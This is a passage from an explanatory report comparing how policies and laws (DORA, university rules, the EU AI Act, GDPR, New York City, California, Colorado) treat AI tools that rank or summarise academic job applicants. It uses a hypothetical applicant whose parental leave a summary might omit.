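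Signing the agreement doesn't guarantee that committees will follow it. The agreement had 923 signatories in January 2026, including the National Research Council of Italy. A study in *Research Evaluation and Scientific Autonomy under Pressure*, conference proceedings edited by Peruginelli, Faro and colleagues (2026), examined 4,090 criteria that 90 of the council's committees had set for promotions. Many committees gave priority to qualitative judgement, but a substantial share still used mechanical scoring for some contributions.

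| Policy | Binding? | Does it address AI summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Internal guidance for its own staff | Yes, allows them if staff check them |
| Dickinson College | Yes, for outside reviewers of its faculty | Yes, bans reviewers from using LLMs to write them |
| AAUP | No | Only as part of AI in employment decisions |
| European research guidelines | No | Yes, mainly to protect confidential information |
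| DORA and CoARA | Voluntary commitments | No |

### A tool that ranks and a tool that summarises

Suppose one university buys software that ranks its 60 applicants, and another buys software that writes a short factual summary of each applicant, with no scores or recommendations.

| Rules | Ranking tool | Summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | Probably not high-risk if it presents facts without judging them |
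| GDPR | Rights to see and correct data, plus Article 22 if the committee relies heavily on the ranking | Rights to see and correct data |
| US federal discrimination law | Applies | Applies |
| New York City | Audit and notice, if the ranking substantially assists or replaces the committee's judgement | Outside the law |
| California | Applies | Probably applies, since a summary can help people decide |
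| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction and review | Outside the act |

Many products that vendors call summaries would not qualify for the lighter treatment. Hirezon's summary, for example, marks each job requirement as met or missing. The Commission's draft treats assessing a candidate against the selection criteria as high-risk, and Colorado's act covers classifications that materially influence a decision. A sentence calling Duarte's output "modest" is also a judgement. The Commission's draft also treats connected tools as one system, so a vendor can't exempt a summary that feeds into a ranking by selling it as a separate module.

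The exemptions also leave a gap, because a purely factual summary can still omit Duarte's parental leave. Under the GDPR, she could ask the university to complete the information it holds about her. But she would first have to know what was missing, and she will probably find out too late unless the university shows her the summary before the committee meets.
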